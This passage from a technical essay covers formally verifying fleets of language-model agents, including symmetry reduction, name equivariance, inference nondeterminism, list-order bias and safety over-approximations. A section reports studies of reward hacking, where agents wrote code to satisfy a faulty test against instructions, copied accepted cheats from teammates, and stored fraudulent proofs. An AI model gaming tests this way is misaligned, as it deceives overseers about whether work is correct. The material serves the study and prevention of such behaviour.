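Random sampling of answers doesn't break the symmetry, because two workers in the same situation need to have the same options but can choose different ones.

If the property involves probabilities, workers of the same type must also have the same probability of choosing each option. Operators can often adjust the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely answers more or less common. Two workers with different temperatures may have the same options but different probabilities of choosing them. They can then share a type in an ordinary check but need separate types in a probabilistic one.

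If all the workers in a fleet start their random number generators from the same seed, they make the same draws. An ordinary safety check that lets every worker choose independently still covers this fleet, since it includes the case where all the choices agree. But a probabilistic result may fail. If the dining philosophers in Lehmann and Rabin's randomised algorithm all make the same draws and take turns, nothing breaks the symmetry between them, so they reach for the same side in every round and nobody ever eats.

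### Agents that read names

Names are harder to handle than any of these differences. A model checker can rename an agent everywhere in a state, but the real agent may respond differently to the new name. Suppose an agent reads "You are Agent 1. Agents 2 and 3 are waiting. Who goes first?" and answers "Agent 2" with probability 60%. Renaming 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 turns the prompt into "You are Agent 2. Agents 3 and 1 are waiting. Who goes first?" For the symmetry to hold, an agent that reads this new prompt must answer "Agent 3" with probability 60%.

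This condition is called equivariance. If c is the agent's context and a is its answer, it requires

p(a | c) = p(πa | πc)

for every permutation π of the names. An answer that contains no names, such as "wait", must keep the same probability after the renaming.

Nothing in an ordinary language model guarantees this. The network represents each token, a word or piece of a word, by a list of numbers called an embedding, which it learns in training. A lemma in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) makes clear what is missing. It proves that

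p_θ(a | c) = p_θ′(πa | πc),

where θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the same weights after the embeddings, and the matching weights that score each token as a possible output, have been permuted in the same way as the names. So renaming is harmless if you also edit the network. In a real fleet, every agent uses θ, and the lemma doesn't say that θ and θ′ give the same probabilities.

A model would treat agents' names as interchangeable if they all had the same embedding, but then an agent couldn't tell its teammates apart. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) describe this as a trade-off in standard models, whose embeddings have to distinguish the symbols even though any reliance on which symbol is which undermines invariance to renaming. They argue that neither prompting nor training on renamed examples can remove the problem by itself. Numbers are especially awkward names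 because a model has seen "1" come before "2" in many texts. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) reports that renumbering graphs and shuffling their lists of edges lowered one language model's score by 15 percentage points.

Işık and Li's solution is an architecture that processes k versions of the input in parallel for k interchangeable names. In each version, one name has a special embedding and all the others share a placeholder. The same weights process every version, and the network averages the results. Renaming only changes the order of the versions, and an average doesn't depend on order, so the renamed input always produces the renamed output. Işık and Li prove this and test the network on copying and logic tasks. They say that a little fine-tuning can convert an existing model, but an operator who rents a model can't make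 that change.

They also use a score for how close an ordinary model comes. You rename one input in n different ways, run the model on each version, undo the renaming in the outputs and count the distinct results, u. The score is 1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1), which is 1 if all the outputs agree and 0 if they all differ. A score of 1 on each of a thousand inputs would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the outputs will agree on the next input.

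The order of a list can also break the symmetry. In the example above, the renamed context mentions "Agents 3 and 1", but software that sorts its lists would print "Agents 1 and 3". The agent therefore has to ignore the order of its teammates as well as their names. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) explains why an ordinary language model isn't guaranteed to do so. The model's position encodings mark each token's position, and its causal mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. Removing the position encodings isn't enough, because the network can still infer the order from the mask.

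Egressy and Stühmer remove both, then restore the order within each list item. Every item starts from the same position number, so no item comes first. A new mask prevents items from drawing on one another, because otherwise the network could mix up which words belong to which item. They prove that the resulting model gives the same output for every order of the items. The guarantee still requires higher-precision arithmetic than usual, because computers round slightly differently when they add the same numbers in a different order.

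An unmodified model can get the same protection by running on every possible order and taking a majority vote. This is feasible for a question with four possible answers, which can be listed in 24 orders, but a worker with 19 teammates would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ runs for each decision.

Ip and Dill's scalarset avoids these problems by limiting what a program may do with names. A language model has no such limits. A copy named Agent 1 may act as the leader, because leaders often come first, and delete a lock that Agent 12 would have left alone. By the earlier test, this difference is in the code, because the weights contain something like a rule about Agent 1, though the engineer can't find it by reading them.

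The engineer can move the difference into the state by storing the name each worker reads in a local variable. But if the worker's options depend on that variable, 20 names leave the checker with as many states to explore as 20 different prompts would. Keeping names out of the context is better where possible. Often the context only needs to include the fact that another worker has the lock, and the lock service can record which one.

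### Interchangeable roles

Even perfectly equivariant agents may have jobs that aren't interchangeable. Researchers in multi-agent decision-making study this with decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs). At each step, every agent chooses an action based on what it has done and observed so far. The joint action determines the probabilities of the next state, and all the agents receive the same reward.

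*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) defines two multi-agent decision problems as the same apart from their labels if a one-to-one renaming of agents, states, actions and observations turns one into the other while preserving the transition and observation probabilities, the rewards and the starting probabilities. An automorphism is such a renaming from a problem to itself. It also acts on policies, the rules by which agents choose actions. Each agent takes over the policy of the agent it replaces, with the labels translated. A joint policy that stays the same under this operation satisfies the equivariance equation.

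Treutlein and colleagues illustrate the effect of symmetry with a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. If the nine have no labels, the agents can only choose among them at random and match one time in nine, so they do better with the tenth lever. Copies of a language model that see numbered levers might all choose lever 1 and get the full reward. A bias toward one label, which breaks the symmetry for a model checker, can therefore help a fleet coordinate.

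Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a broader idea of symmetry to define types of agents. Their agents may have different rewards, and a run has a fixed maximum length. For any joint policy μ, let V(μ) list the expected future reward of every agent from every state and history. A renaming g is a policy-evaluation symmetry if

V(g·μ) = g·V(μ)

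for every joint policy μ in which agents choose independently. In other words, exchanging the agents' policies and then calculating the values gives the same result as calculating the values first and then exchanging them.

These symmetries form a group, and two agents have the same structural type if some symmetry maps one to the other, so the types are the orbits of agents under the group. Two agents of the same type can't always be swapped. For example, three agents in a one-way ring can have the same type although only the three rotations are symmetries, so a checker couldn't sort or count them as if all six permutations were allowed.

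Wang and Lawry prove that a renaming is a policy-evaluation symmetry if it separately preserves the transition probabilities, the observation probabilities and the rewards. The proof works backwards from the end of the run:

1. After the last step there is no more reward to come, so all the values are zero and match.
2. Assume that the values match from step t + 1 onwards. The value at step t is a sum over all possible joint actions, next states and observations. Each term multiplies their probabilities by the immediate reward plus the value of what follows.
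3. The renaming pairs each term with one term of the renamed sum. The action probabilities match because the policies moved with the agents. The other probabilities and the rewards match because the renaming preserves them, and the later values match by assumption.
4. The two sums are therefore equal, and the argument continues back to the first step.

The converse is false. In Wang and Lawry's counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the next state is L, M or H, which are worth 0, 1 and 2. The first two rows of the table show the probabilities when the agents choose differently. The last row is a variation on their example:

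| Choices of agents 1 and 2 | L | M | H | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 5/12 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, altered | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Exchanging the agents changes the probability of M from 1/3 to 1/6, so the exchange doesn't preserve the transitions. But the average worth stays the same, and Wang and Lawry choose the observations so that their overall probabilities also match. Every policy therefore has matching values after the exchange, and the two agents have the same structural type.

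This definition preserves expected values, but a model checker must determine which states the system can reach. With the altered row, all the values still match, but the system can no longer move to M when agent 1 chooses 0 and agent 2 chooses 1. Suppose M is a state in which two workers deploy at once, and each agent's fixed choice is part of the state. If the checker merges the two arrangements and keeps the altered one, it never finds M, although the other arrangement leads there with probability 1/6. Wang and Lawry acknowledge that their symmetries can relate runs with different probabilities as long as the averages agree.

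Their example of a common reward is easier to connect to a fleet. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward equal to agent 1's choice. Their rewards are always identical, but only agent 1 can affect them. Relabelling the actions can't make the agents symmetric, because swapping them would require agent 2's choice to determine the reward. Similarly, twenty workers may all aim for a successful release, but they aren't interchangeable if only one of them can deploy.

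This example also shows that the two kinds of symmetry differ in the other direction. Exchanging the agents trivially preserves which states the system can reach, because there is only one, but the agents have different structural types. A checker can rely on the stricter renamings of Treutlein and colleagues, which preserve transitions, if the model allows each agent every available action or if the agents' policies are also equivariant.

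Changing the agents' rewards can change their types. For example, two agents have different types if agent 1 gets credit for the work of both and agent 2 gets none, but they can have the same type if both receive the total instead. Wang and Lawry prove that adding up rewards in this way never puts agents of the same type into different types if their rewards have equal weight in the sum.

Training doesn't change the agents' types, because the definition covers every policy they could follow, but it can change whether their actual policy is equivariant. Wang and Lawry cite earlier research on how a shared policy can produce apparently different behaviour when its input includes the agents' identifiers. Twenty copies of a language model in identical jobs can therefore have one structural type and still act differently because each has a different name in its input.

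## Do copies of a model behave alike in experiments?

Two workers that answer the same prompt differently may still be interchangeable. If both draw their answers at random from the same distribution, the difference is due to chance, and a second trial could just as easily reverse it. An asymmetry is a difference that stays tied to a particular name, slot, list position or server over many trials.

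Copies that follow the same rule can behave differently after different experiences, so even a lasting difference between them isn't always an asymmetry. If worker 3 skips a test that worker 5 runs, we can check for an asymmetry by giving worker 5 worker 3's notes and seeing whether it skips the test too.

An ordinary safety check compares only which actions the workers can take, so a difference in how often they take each action matters less than an action that only one of them would ever take.

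### Identical requests at temperature zero

A language model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ. At temperature T, the software picks token i with probability

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one, so at temperature zero the software picks that token. Identical requests should then produce identical text.

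Copies of a model often behave differently. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

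The cause is rounding, which can make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same request gets slightly different scores at different times. These differences can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied. When the lab made the server add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the server slower. With a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

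Later studies measured where this noise matters. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several GPUs, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs also change the answers, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil in which accuracy on one set of tasks varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

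These effects don't make workers asymmetric if all workers send their requests to the same pool of servers, because their requests are then processed in the same mix of batch sizes. They could if worker 1 always used one type of GPU and worker 2 always used another. The position of a request within its batch could matter too. According to Thinking Machines Lab, most software for multiplying matrices gives a request the same result in any position, but software that uses a method called stream-k doesn't.

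An operator may also be unable to run a model at temperature zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models don't support the setting, and that the gateway OpenRouter accepts the setting but doesn't apply it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that exact repetition requires both a fixed seed for the random choices and a server whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch.

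### Names and places in a list

Agents that choose among other agents provide clearer evidence of asymmetry. In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (2023), agents with random names formed a network by choosing whom to link to. A few agents collected the great majority of the links, partly because the language model favoured certain sequences of letters. Renaming the agents in the prompts removed this part of the effect. The preference violates equivariance because it depended on an agent's name, not its situation.

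That model is old, but *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) still lists a preference for certain agent names as a possible distortion of its results, though probably a minor one when agents also have meaningful attributes to go by.

An option's place in a list can have a similar effect. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten answers to a dilemma, each reflecting a different group of cultures, and balanced the order of the answers across trials. If order made no difference, each answer would have been listed first in 10% of the trials in which it was chosen. For two of the ten cultural groups, the share was between 15% and 16%. This bias is negligible by the benchmark's statistical measure, which is reasonable for a study of cultural preferences but not for a proof that needs exact symmetry. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026),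 choices moved further towards the start of the list as lists grew longer. Reversing the index numbers showed that the order mattered more than the numbers.

If a worker picks a teammate from a list that always begins with worker 1, worker 1 will probably get more than its share of the work. Shuffling the list for every decision removes this bias, because each teammate is then equally likely to come first.

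A low temperature makes such a bias more serious for a model checker. Suppose a worker hands over to worker 1 with probability 51% and to worker 2 with probability 49%. Both handovers are possible, so an ordinary safety check can treat the two workers as interchangeable. At temperature zero, the worker always chooses worker 1, so a handover to worker 2 is no longer possible.

### Labels that agents share

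Agents can also react strongly to labels that don't reflect any real difference between them. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put agents from several model families into games where they had to agree on a leader or on a peer to remove. When the agents could see one another's model family, they split into groups by family, although nothing in the task rewarded this. When the researchers shuffled the family names, the agents grouped by the false names, and they grouped just as readily by arbitrary colours.

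In the removal game, twelve agents with shuffled colour labels formed groups that matched those labels with a score of 0.72 to 0.75, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an exact match. The same groups scored about zero when compared with the agents' true model families. No experiment without labels showed such groups.

The rule "agree with agents of my own colour" is symmetric, even though it looks like it breaks the symmetry. If two agents swap places and take their colours with them, the rule works as before. Suppose twelve copies of one model have four colours, with three agents per colour. Agents of the same colour can change places in (3!)⁴ = 1,296 ways, and whole colours can change places in 4! = 24 ways, so 31,104 of the 479,001,600 permutations of the agents are still symmetries. If the copies also ranked all four colours from most to least preferred, whole colours could no longer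 change places, and only 1,296 symmetries would remain.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's preference for its own work. Del Giudice and colleagues cite a finding by Choi and colleagues that agents in a debate weigh their own earlier answer differently from a peer's. Swapping two agents also swaps which answer each treats as its own, so this bias is symmetric too.

Comparing agents' average behavior is a poor substitute for such reasoning. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) had groups of agents plan a project in a chat and used two other language models to mark each message for traits such as leading or agreeing. Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B had similar profiles, with an average similarity of 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.56 in groups of different models. But when the mixed groups received no system prompt, their similarity rose to 0.89. Agents with different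 weights can therefore look more alike than copies do. A score below 1 also doesn't show that the copies were asymmetric, because profiles based on a limited number of messages also differ by chance.

### Speaking order

In many fleets, agents speak in a fixed order. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested teams of one strong model and two copies of a weaker one on multiple-choice questions. When the strong model and the weaker copies would have answered differently on their own and the team chose one of those answers, it chose the strong model's answer in 79.8% of cases if the strong model spoke first and in 58.8% if it spoke last. Accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last.

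*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found a weaker effect of speaking order. The study assigned three agents neutral, Republican and Democratic roles and tried all six speaking orders. The first speaker shifted the agents' attitudes towards its own side in the early rounds, but the order made little difference by the closing remarks.

These agents differed in weights or roles, so neither experiment measures the advantage of speaking first among identical copies. The first speaker seems likely to have some advantage, since it answers without having read anyone else's answer. This asymmetry would come from the protocol, even if the model treated every speaker alike. A fixed speaking order is like a fixed priority for the lock, and an engineer can restore the symmetry by letting any agent speak next.

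### Copies that drift apart

Copies that start alike can end up in different roles. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents a guessing game. Each agent proposed a number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

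Riedl ran 200 groups in each condition and tested whether a statistical model fitted the guesses better when it included a separate term for each agent. When the prompts were identical, the agents in many groups differed, but only through random noise and temporary drift. When each agent had a persona, with its own occupation and personality, the differences were stable. The personas act like different prompts, so they belong in the state. The results without personas are good evidence that copies can be interchangeable, though only in a game where agents see no names and no lists.

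Interaction between copies can make chance differences permanent. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recommend songs from a list of 48. They tested 13 models, and all the agents in a population ran the same model. When agents chose independently, two random halves of a population recommended nearly the same songs. The researchers then ran eight parallel worlds of 720 agents in which each agent could see how many recommendations every song already had. Different songs became popular in different worlds. For 12 of the 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its popularity among independent agents did. When the list also put the most popular songs first, this was true of all 13.

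All eight worlds had the same model, songs and procedure. Their results differed because the counts preserved early chance differences, so the worlds reached different states under the same rule. Testing a single world therefore shows only one of the many histories that the rule allows.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) examines how populations of LLM agents settle on a convention. Agents meet in pairs, each picks a name from a list, and they succeed if the names match. Whole populations come to use the same name. The researchers shuffled the list for every agent at every meeting, so position in the list can't explain which name wins.

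When the agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, the population always settled on A, because individual agents already preferred it before they had any memory of earlier meetings. All the agents share this bias, so it doesn't make them asymmetric, but it would if the letters were the agents' names. Copies electing a leader from agents A to Z might elect agent A every time, and a checker could then no longer swap A with any other agent.

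Transplanting memory from one agent to another can transfer a difference in behaviour. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a persona and an accumulated memory are each enough to change an agent's behaviour, as we would expect if copies share a rule and differ in their local states. Its transplants used twenty recipients but only one donor.

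### How cheating spreads among copies

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions told them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

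Working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
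| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Small changes in wording also mattered. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

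Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when honest agents posted no warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the others.

These large differences between copies with identical weights and instructions don't show an asymmetry, because what an agent had seen is part of its local state, and any other copy might have done the same after seeing the same record. Some of the networks were regular grids that wrapped around at the edges, so shifting every agent by the same number of places wouldn't change who was next to whom. In others, Vaid had reshuffled the links, which almost certainly leaves no symmetry except the identity. Every agent still had six neighbours,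 so Namjoshi's local symmetry could apply to both kinds of network, provided that agents ignore the order in which they see their neighbours' code. None of the 17 experiments varies that order.

A proof about a fleet can be wrong if the formal model omits something the agents might do. An engineer who tested Claude Opus 5.5 alone, or GPT-4.1 with no cheat in view, might leave out cheating because it was absent or rare. That would be a serious mistake for GPT-4.1, which usually cheats once it has seen one accepted cheat. Agents can see each other's cheats outside controlled experiments too. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a shared library that automatically stored fraudulent proofs, where other agents found them.

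### A direct test of interchangeability

An engineer with logs of many runs can start by counting how often each worker plays each role. If the workers start alike and follow symmetric rules, the counts for each role should be about equal. With 20 workers and 1,000 independent runs, each worker should be the first to deploy in about 50 runs, with a standard deviation of about 7. If worker 1 is first in 90, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

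A swap test gives stronger evidence, and it also works when the workers start in different states:

1. Choose a starting state, for example one in which worker 1 has the lock and worker 2 is waiting.
2. Run the fleet N times from this state and record the trace of each run, meaning the sequence of requests, messages and deployments.
3. Swap the two workers' names and slots. Every prompt, message and file now calls the worker with the lock "worker 2", and that worker takes over worker 2's server, turn and place in lists.
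4. Run the fleet another N times, alternating with the original runs so that both sets meet the same load on the servers.
5. Undo the renaming in the second set of traces and compare the two sets.

Long traces are rarely identical, so the engineer compares something simpler, such as how often the worker with the lock releases it within ten steps. To see whether a difference could be chance, the engineer mixes all 2N traces, divides them at random into two sets of N, and measures the difference again. If fewer than 5% of many such divisions give a difference at least as large as the original, the workers are probably not interchangeable. Repeating the test with only the names swapped, or only the servers, helps to find the cause.

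Detecting a small difference takes many runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rate from 50% to 60%, the engineer needs about 390 runs of each version, and for a rise from 50% to 55%, nearly 1,600. A fleet of 20 workers has 190 possible swaps, but the 19 swaps between workers with neighbouring numbers generate all the permutations, so testing those is enough if the symmetry is exact. If it is only approximate, small deviations can add up over several swaps.

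Some providers return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. If an answer is a single token, one request can then show its probability, which would otherwise take hundreds of runs to estimate. This works less well for models that reason before they answer, because the answer's probability then depends on the reasoning.

Log-probabilities can also help test whether two workers run the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses them to monitor commercial services and shows that they fluctuate even when the request doesn't change, as when GPT-4.1 received the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks. Two endpoints that return different log-probabilities may therefore still serve the same model. The engineer has to collect many replies from each and compare the distributions, for example with the random divisions used in the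 swap test.

*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) proposes a stricter check, in which other copies regenerate random segments of an agent's output and look for an exact match. Suppose 2 of 20 segments come from another model, and five checkers each test three segments. Each checker misses both false segments with probability C(18,3)/C(20,3) ≈ 0.72, so all five miss them with probability 0.72⁵ ≈ 0.19, and at least one detects the substitution about 81% of the time. Regenerating the last 50 tokens of a 792-token answer took 2.6 seconds, compared with 32 seconds for the whole answer. But the method requires identical hardware and software, and on servers where the results of arithmetic depend on the batch, even a copy that generated all of its own output could fail the check.

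### What zero differences in N runs can establish

Suppose an engineer runs a test N times and never sees a certain forbidden action. If the true rate of the action is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ᴺ. At 95% confidence, the engineer can rule out any rate for which this probability is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean result in 1,000 runs therefore shows only that the rate is below about 0.3%. A fleet that makes 100,000 such decisions a day could still take the forbidden action 300 times a day.

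Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of the 84 cases in Vaid's test, which suggests a rate below about 3.5%. A short test can easily miss a rare difference. In the Feynman experiment, the model answered "New York City" in 8 of 1,000 runs, so a test with 100 runs would have missed that variant 45% of the time.

The formula applies only to situations like those tested. GPT-4.1's rates of 9% and 86% come from the same weights given different records, and even unlimited runs with one record would not have revealed the rate with the other.

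The runs must also be independent, and runs by agents in one fleet usually aren't. On a second problem in Vaid's networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. If these were independent trials, they would suggest a cheating rate below 0.1%. But Vaid counts an agent again in every round, and neighbours see one another's work, so one early cheat might have led to hundreds. The independent trials are the networks, and the study had only 12. Even if all 12 had worked on the second problem, finding no outbreaks would be consistent with a true outbreak rate of up to 22% of networks.

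## Can the proof hold whatever each agent chooses?

Testing cannot prove that a language model will never choose a particular action. A safety proof does not require this guarantee if the formal model lets every agent choose any action the surrounding software permits. The checker then explores every permitted action at every decision, however unlikely. Such a model is called an over-approximation because it allows everything the real fleet can do and usually more.

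*Token Coherence* gives a short example, a specification in which agents keep copies of a shared document. At each step, any agent whose copy is in the right condition may read it, fetch a new one, claim the right to edit, or write. The specification includes no reason for an agent to choose one action over another.

### Why extra behaviour does no harm

Let h be the function that turns a state of the real fleet into a state of the model by leaving out details such as prompts and contexts. The method has three requirements:

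1. h turns every possible starting state of the fleet into a starting state of the model.
2. Whenever the fleet can go from r to r′ in one step, either the model can go from h(r) to h(r′) or these are the same state.
3. If r is a bad state, so is h(r).

Suppose the fleet had a run r₀ → r₁ → … → rₖ that ended in a bad state. Applying h to each state would give a run of the model, perhaps with some repeated states, that also ended in a bad state. So if the checker finds no bad state in the model, the fleet can't reach one either. This holds whichever options each agent prefers, even if two agents in the same situation have opposite preferences.

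Deadlock is an exception because extra steps in the model can hide it. Suppose a reviewer in the model can accept either a draft or a cancellation, but the real agent calls a tool that waits only for a draft. If only a cancellation ever arrives, the real agent is stuck, while the modeled one can still take a step. A proof that the model never deadlocks therefore carries over to the real agents only if they always take one of the steps the model allows them.

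### Making unequal agents interchangeable

In the earlier example, 20 workers with 20 different prompts left the checker with 11,534,336 states, as many as with no symmetry reduction. If the prompts affect only how a worker chooses among its permitted actions, such as how soon it takes a free lock, the engineer can leave them out of the model and give every worker the same options. All the workers in the model then follow the same rules, so the checker stores only 41 states.

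Let Aᵢ(c) be the set of actions that worker i might take in context c, and let ℓ be the local state that the model records for that worker. The model needs a set of options A(ℓ) such that

Aᵢ(c) ⊆ A(ℓ)

for every worker and every context. The options may depend on ℓ but not on i. This is a much weaker condition than equivariance, which requires a renamed input to give the renamed outputs with the same probabilities. Agent 1 may volunteer for every job and Agent 12 for none, as long as the model lets both of them volunteer and both of them decline.

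Every fleet has a fully symmetric over-approximation, however unequal its agents are. If R is the set of steps the fleet can take and G is a group of permutations, we can add every renamed version of every step:

R′ = {(π(s), π(t)) : (s, t) in R, π in G}.

R′ contains R because G contains the identity. Renaming a step of R′ gives another step of R′, because applying two permutations from G in turn is the same as applying one permutation from G. Every permutation in G is therefore an automorphism of the enlarged model, and the checker can search the quotient of that model for any permutation-invariant bad state.

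### False alarms

The enlarged model may allow runs that the fleet can't produce. Suppose only worker 1 has a key to the live server, so it deploys without asking for the lock. Two workers never deploy at once. But adding the renamed steps lets every worker in the model deploy without the lock, so the checker reports a run in which workers 1 and 2 deploy together. This is a false alarm, since worker 2 has no key.

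The engineer can remove the false alarm by giving worker 1 its own type and running the check again. In a fleet of 20, the other 19 workers remain interchangeable. Repeating this process, known as counterexample-guided refinement, adds detail to the model only where a false alarm requires it.

False alarms can be hard to identify with language models. The server will always reject worker 2 without a key, so the engineer can safely dismiss that counterexample. But if the only reason to dismiss a counterexample is that the agent never made the choice that leads to the failure in 1,000 test runs, the engineer should treat it as real, because the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The worker numbers in a counterexample may also mislead, because a run that shows worker 3 deleting a lock may stand for something that only worker 7 would do.

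### What happens to probabilities

A free-choice check gives the same answer whether an agent would make a fatal choice every day or once a century. Calculating a probability requires finding out what the language model would do.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a direct method. A program turns each state it reaches into a prompt, extracts an action from the language model's reply, and follows only that action. This produces a Markov chain, a system whose steps have probabilities and involve no choices, for which the model checker Storm gives exact results. The method requires an agent with no memory and a fixed random seed. It also needs an answer for every reachable state. Symmetry can't reduce the number of answers needed unless the language model is equivariant, because its answer in one state may not match its answer in the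 renamed state.

*AgentGuard* (2025) presents a system that models a running agent as a Markov decision process, which includes both choices and probabilities, and learns the probabilities from the agent's behaviour. This can show that a failure is becoming more likely. But the learned model may omit possible actions that the agent hasn't yet taken, so it can't replace an over-approximation in a safety proof.

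### Stopping the actions that the model leaves out

The formal model must include every step the fleet can take, and a language model can write almost anything. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of being next unless the software excludes the unlikely ones. An engineer therefore can't use the language model's usual behavior to justify a short list of actions. The software has to turn each reply into a listed action or reject it, and the formal model has to allow for rejections.

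Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives an example of two agents with a joint budget of $100,000. If each checks only its own records, one may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, which together exceed the budget. In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes. A gatekeeper written in ordinary code checks each proposal against the whole state and commits it only if it preserves every declared rule. Sterling proves that the rules then hold even if the proposals come from errors or deliberate attacks.

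A design like this may not need a search. If a rule holds in the starting state and every committed change preserves it, the rule holds in every later state, for any number of agents. But a gatekeeper that refused every proposal would also preserve every rule, so this doesn't prove that any work gets done.

The gatekeeper also has to act before an action can cause harm. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) proposes checking each action, recording its acceptance, and only then carrying out any effect outside the system, such as sending an email. A crash between the last two steps would leave a record of an email that was never sent. The paper therefore requires a lasting record of what the system was about to do, and a way to repeat the action safely or compensate for it. However, its formal model doesn't establish that these safeguards work.

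Enforcement can introduce new behaviour. In *Token Coherence*, an agent that gets the right to edit has 30 seconds by default to commit its changes. After that, the system discards them and releases the lock, so a crashed agent can't block the others forever. In tests on slow servers, where replies took more than 20 seconds, this rule often discarded valid work. The paper's formal specification has no step for an expired lock. Leaving that step out of our dispatcher's specification would be dangerous, because if worker 1's lock expired during a deployment, worker 2 could take the lock and start deploying too, unless the server also cut off worker 1.

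### TraceFix

TraceFix, which uses counterexamples to repair coordination protocols, combines free choice with enforcement while the agents run. Xia and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to design the protocols. The model first turns a task description into a topology, which lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, the one-way message channels between them, and the kinds of message each channel may carry.

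The language model then writes a program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation that translates into TLA+. The program gives the agent's steps in order, with an "either/or" statement listing the options wherever the agent has to make a decision. For example, a reviewer may approve a draft or ask for changes, and TLC follows both branches under every order of events.

TLC checks for deadlock and for two agents holding the same lock. It also checks that no agent holds a lock and no messages are unread once all the agents have finished. Each channel can normally hold up to three messages, and TLC reports an error if a run would exceed that limit.

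Xia and colleagues tried this on 48 tasks with three to seven agents each. Thirty protocols passed at the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repair attempts. All the final checks took less than a minute.

The largest search covered 7.7 million states and modeled a team writing a survey paper. Four researchers send data to an analyst, which makes their figures, and submit their sections to a reviewer. In the first version, the analyst's program ended after serving each researcher once. TLC found a 97-step run in which the reviewer asked one researcher for a revision after the analyst had finished. The researcher sent the analyst new data and waited for figures, while the reviewer waited for the revised section and the editor waited for the reviewer. The repaired analyst records which researchers are done and keeps accepting requests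 from the others.

### From the verified protocol to the running fleet

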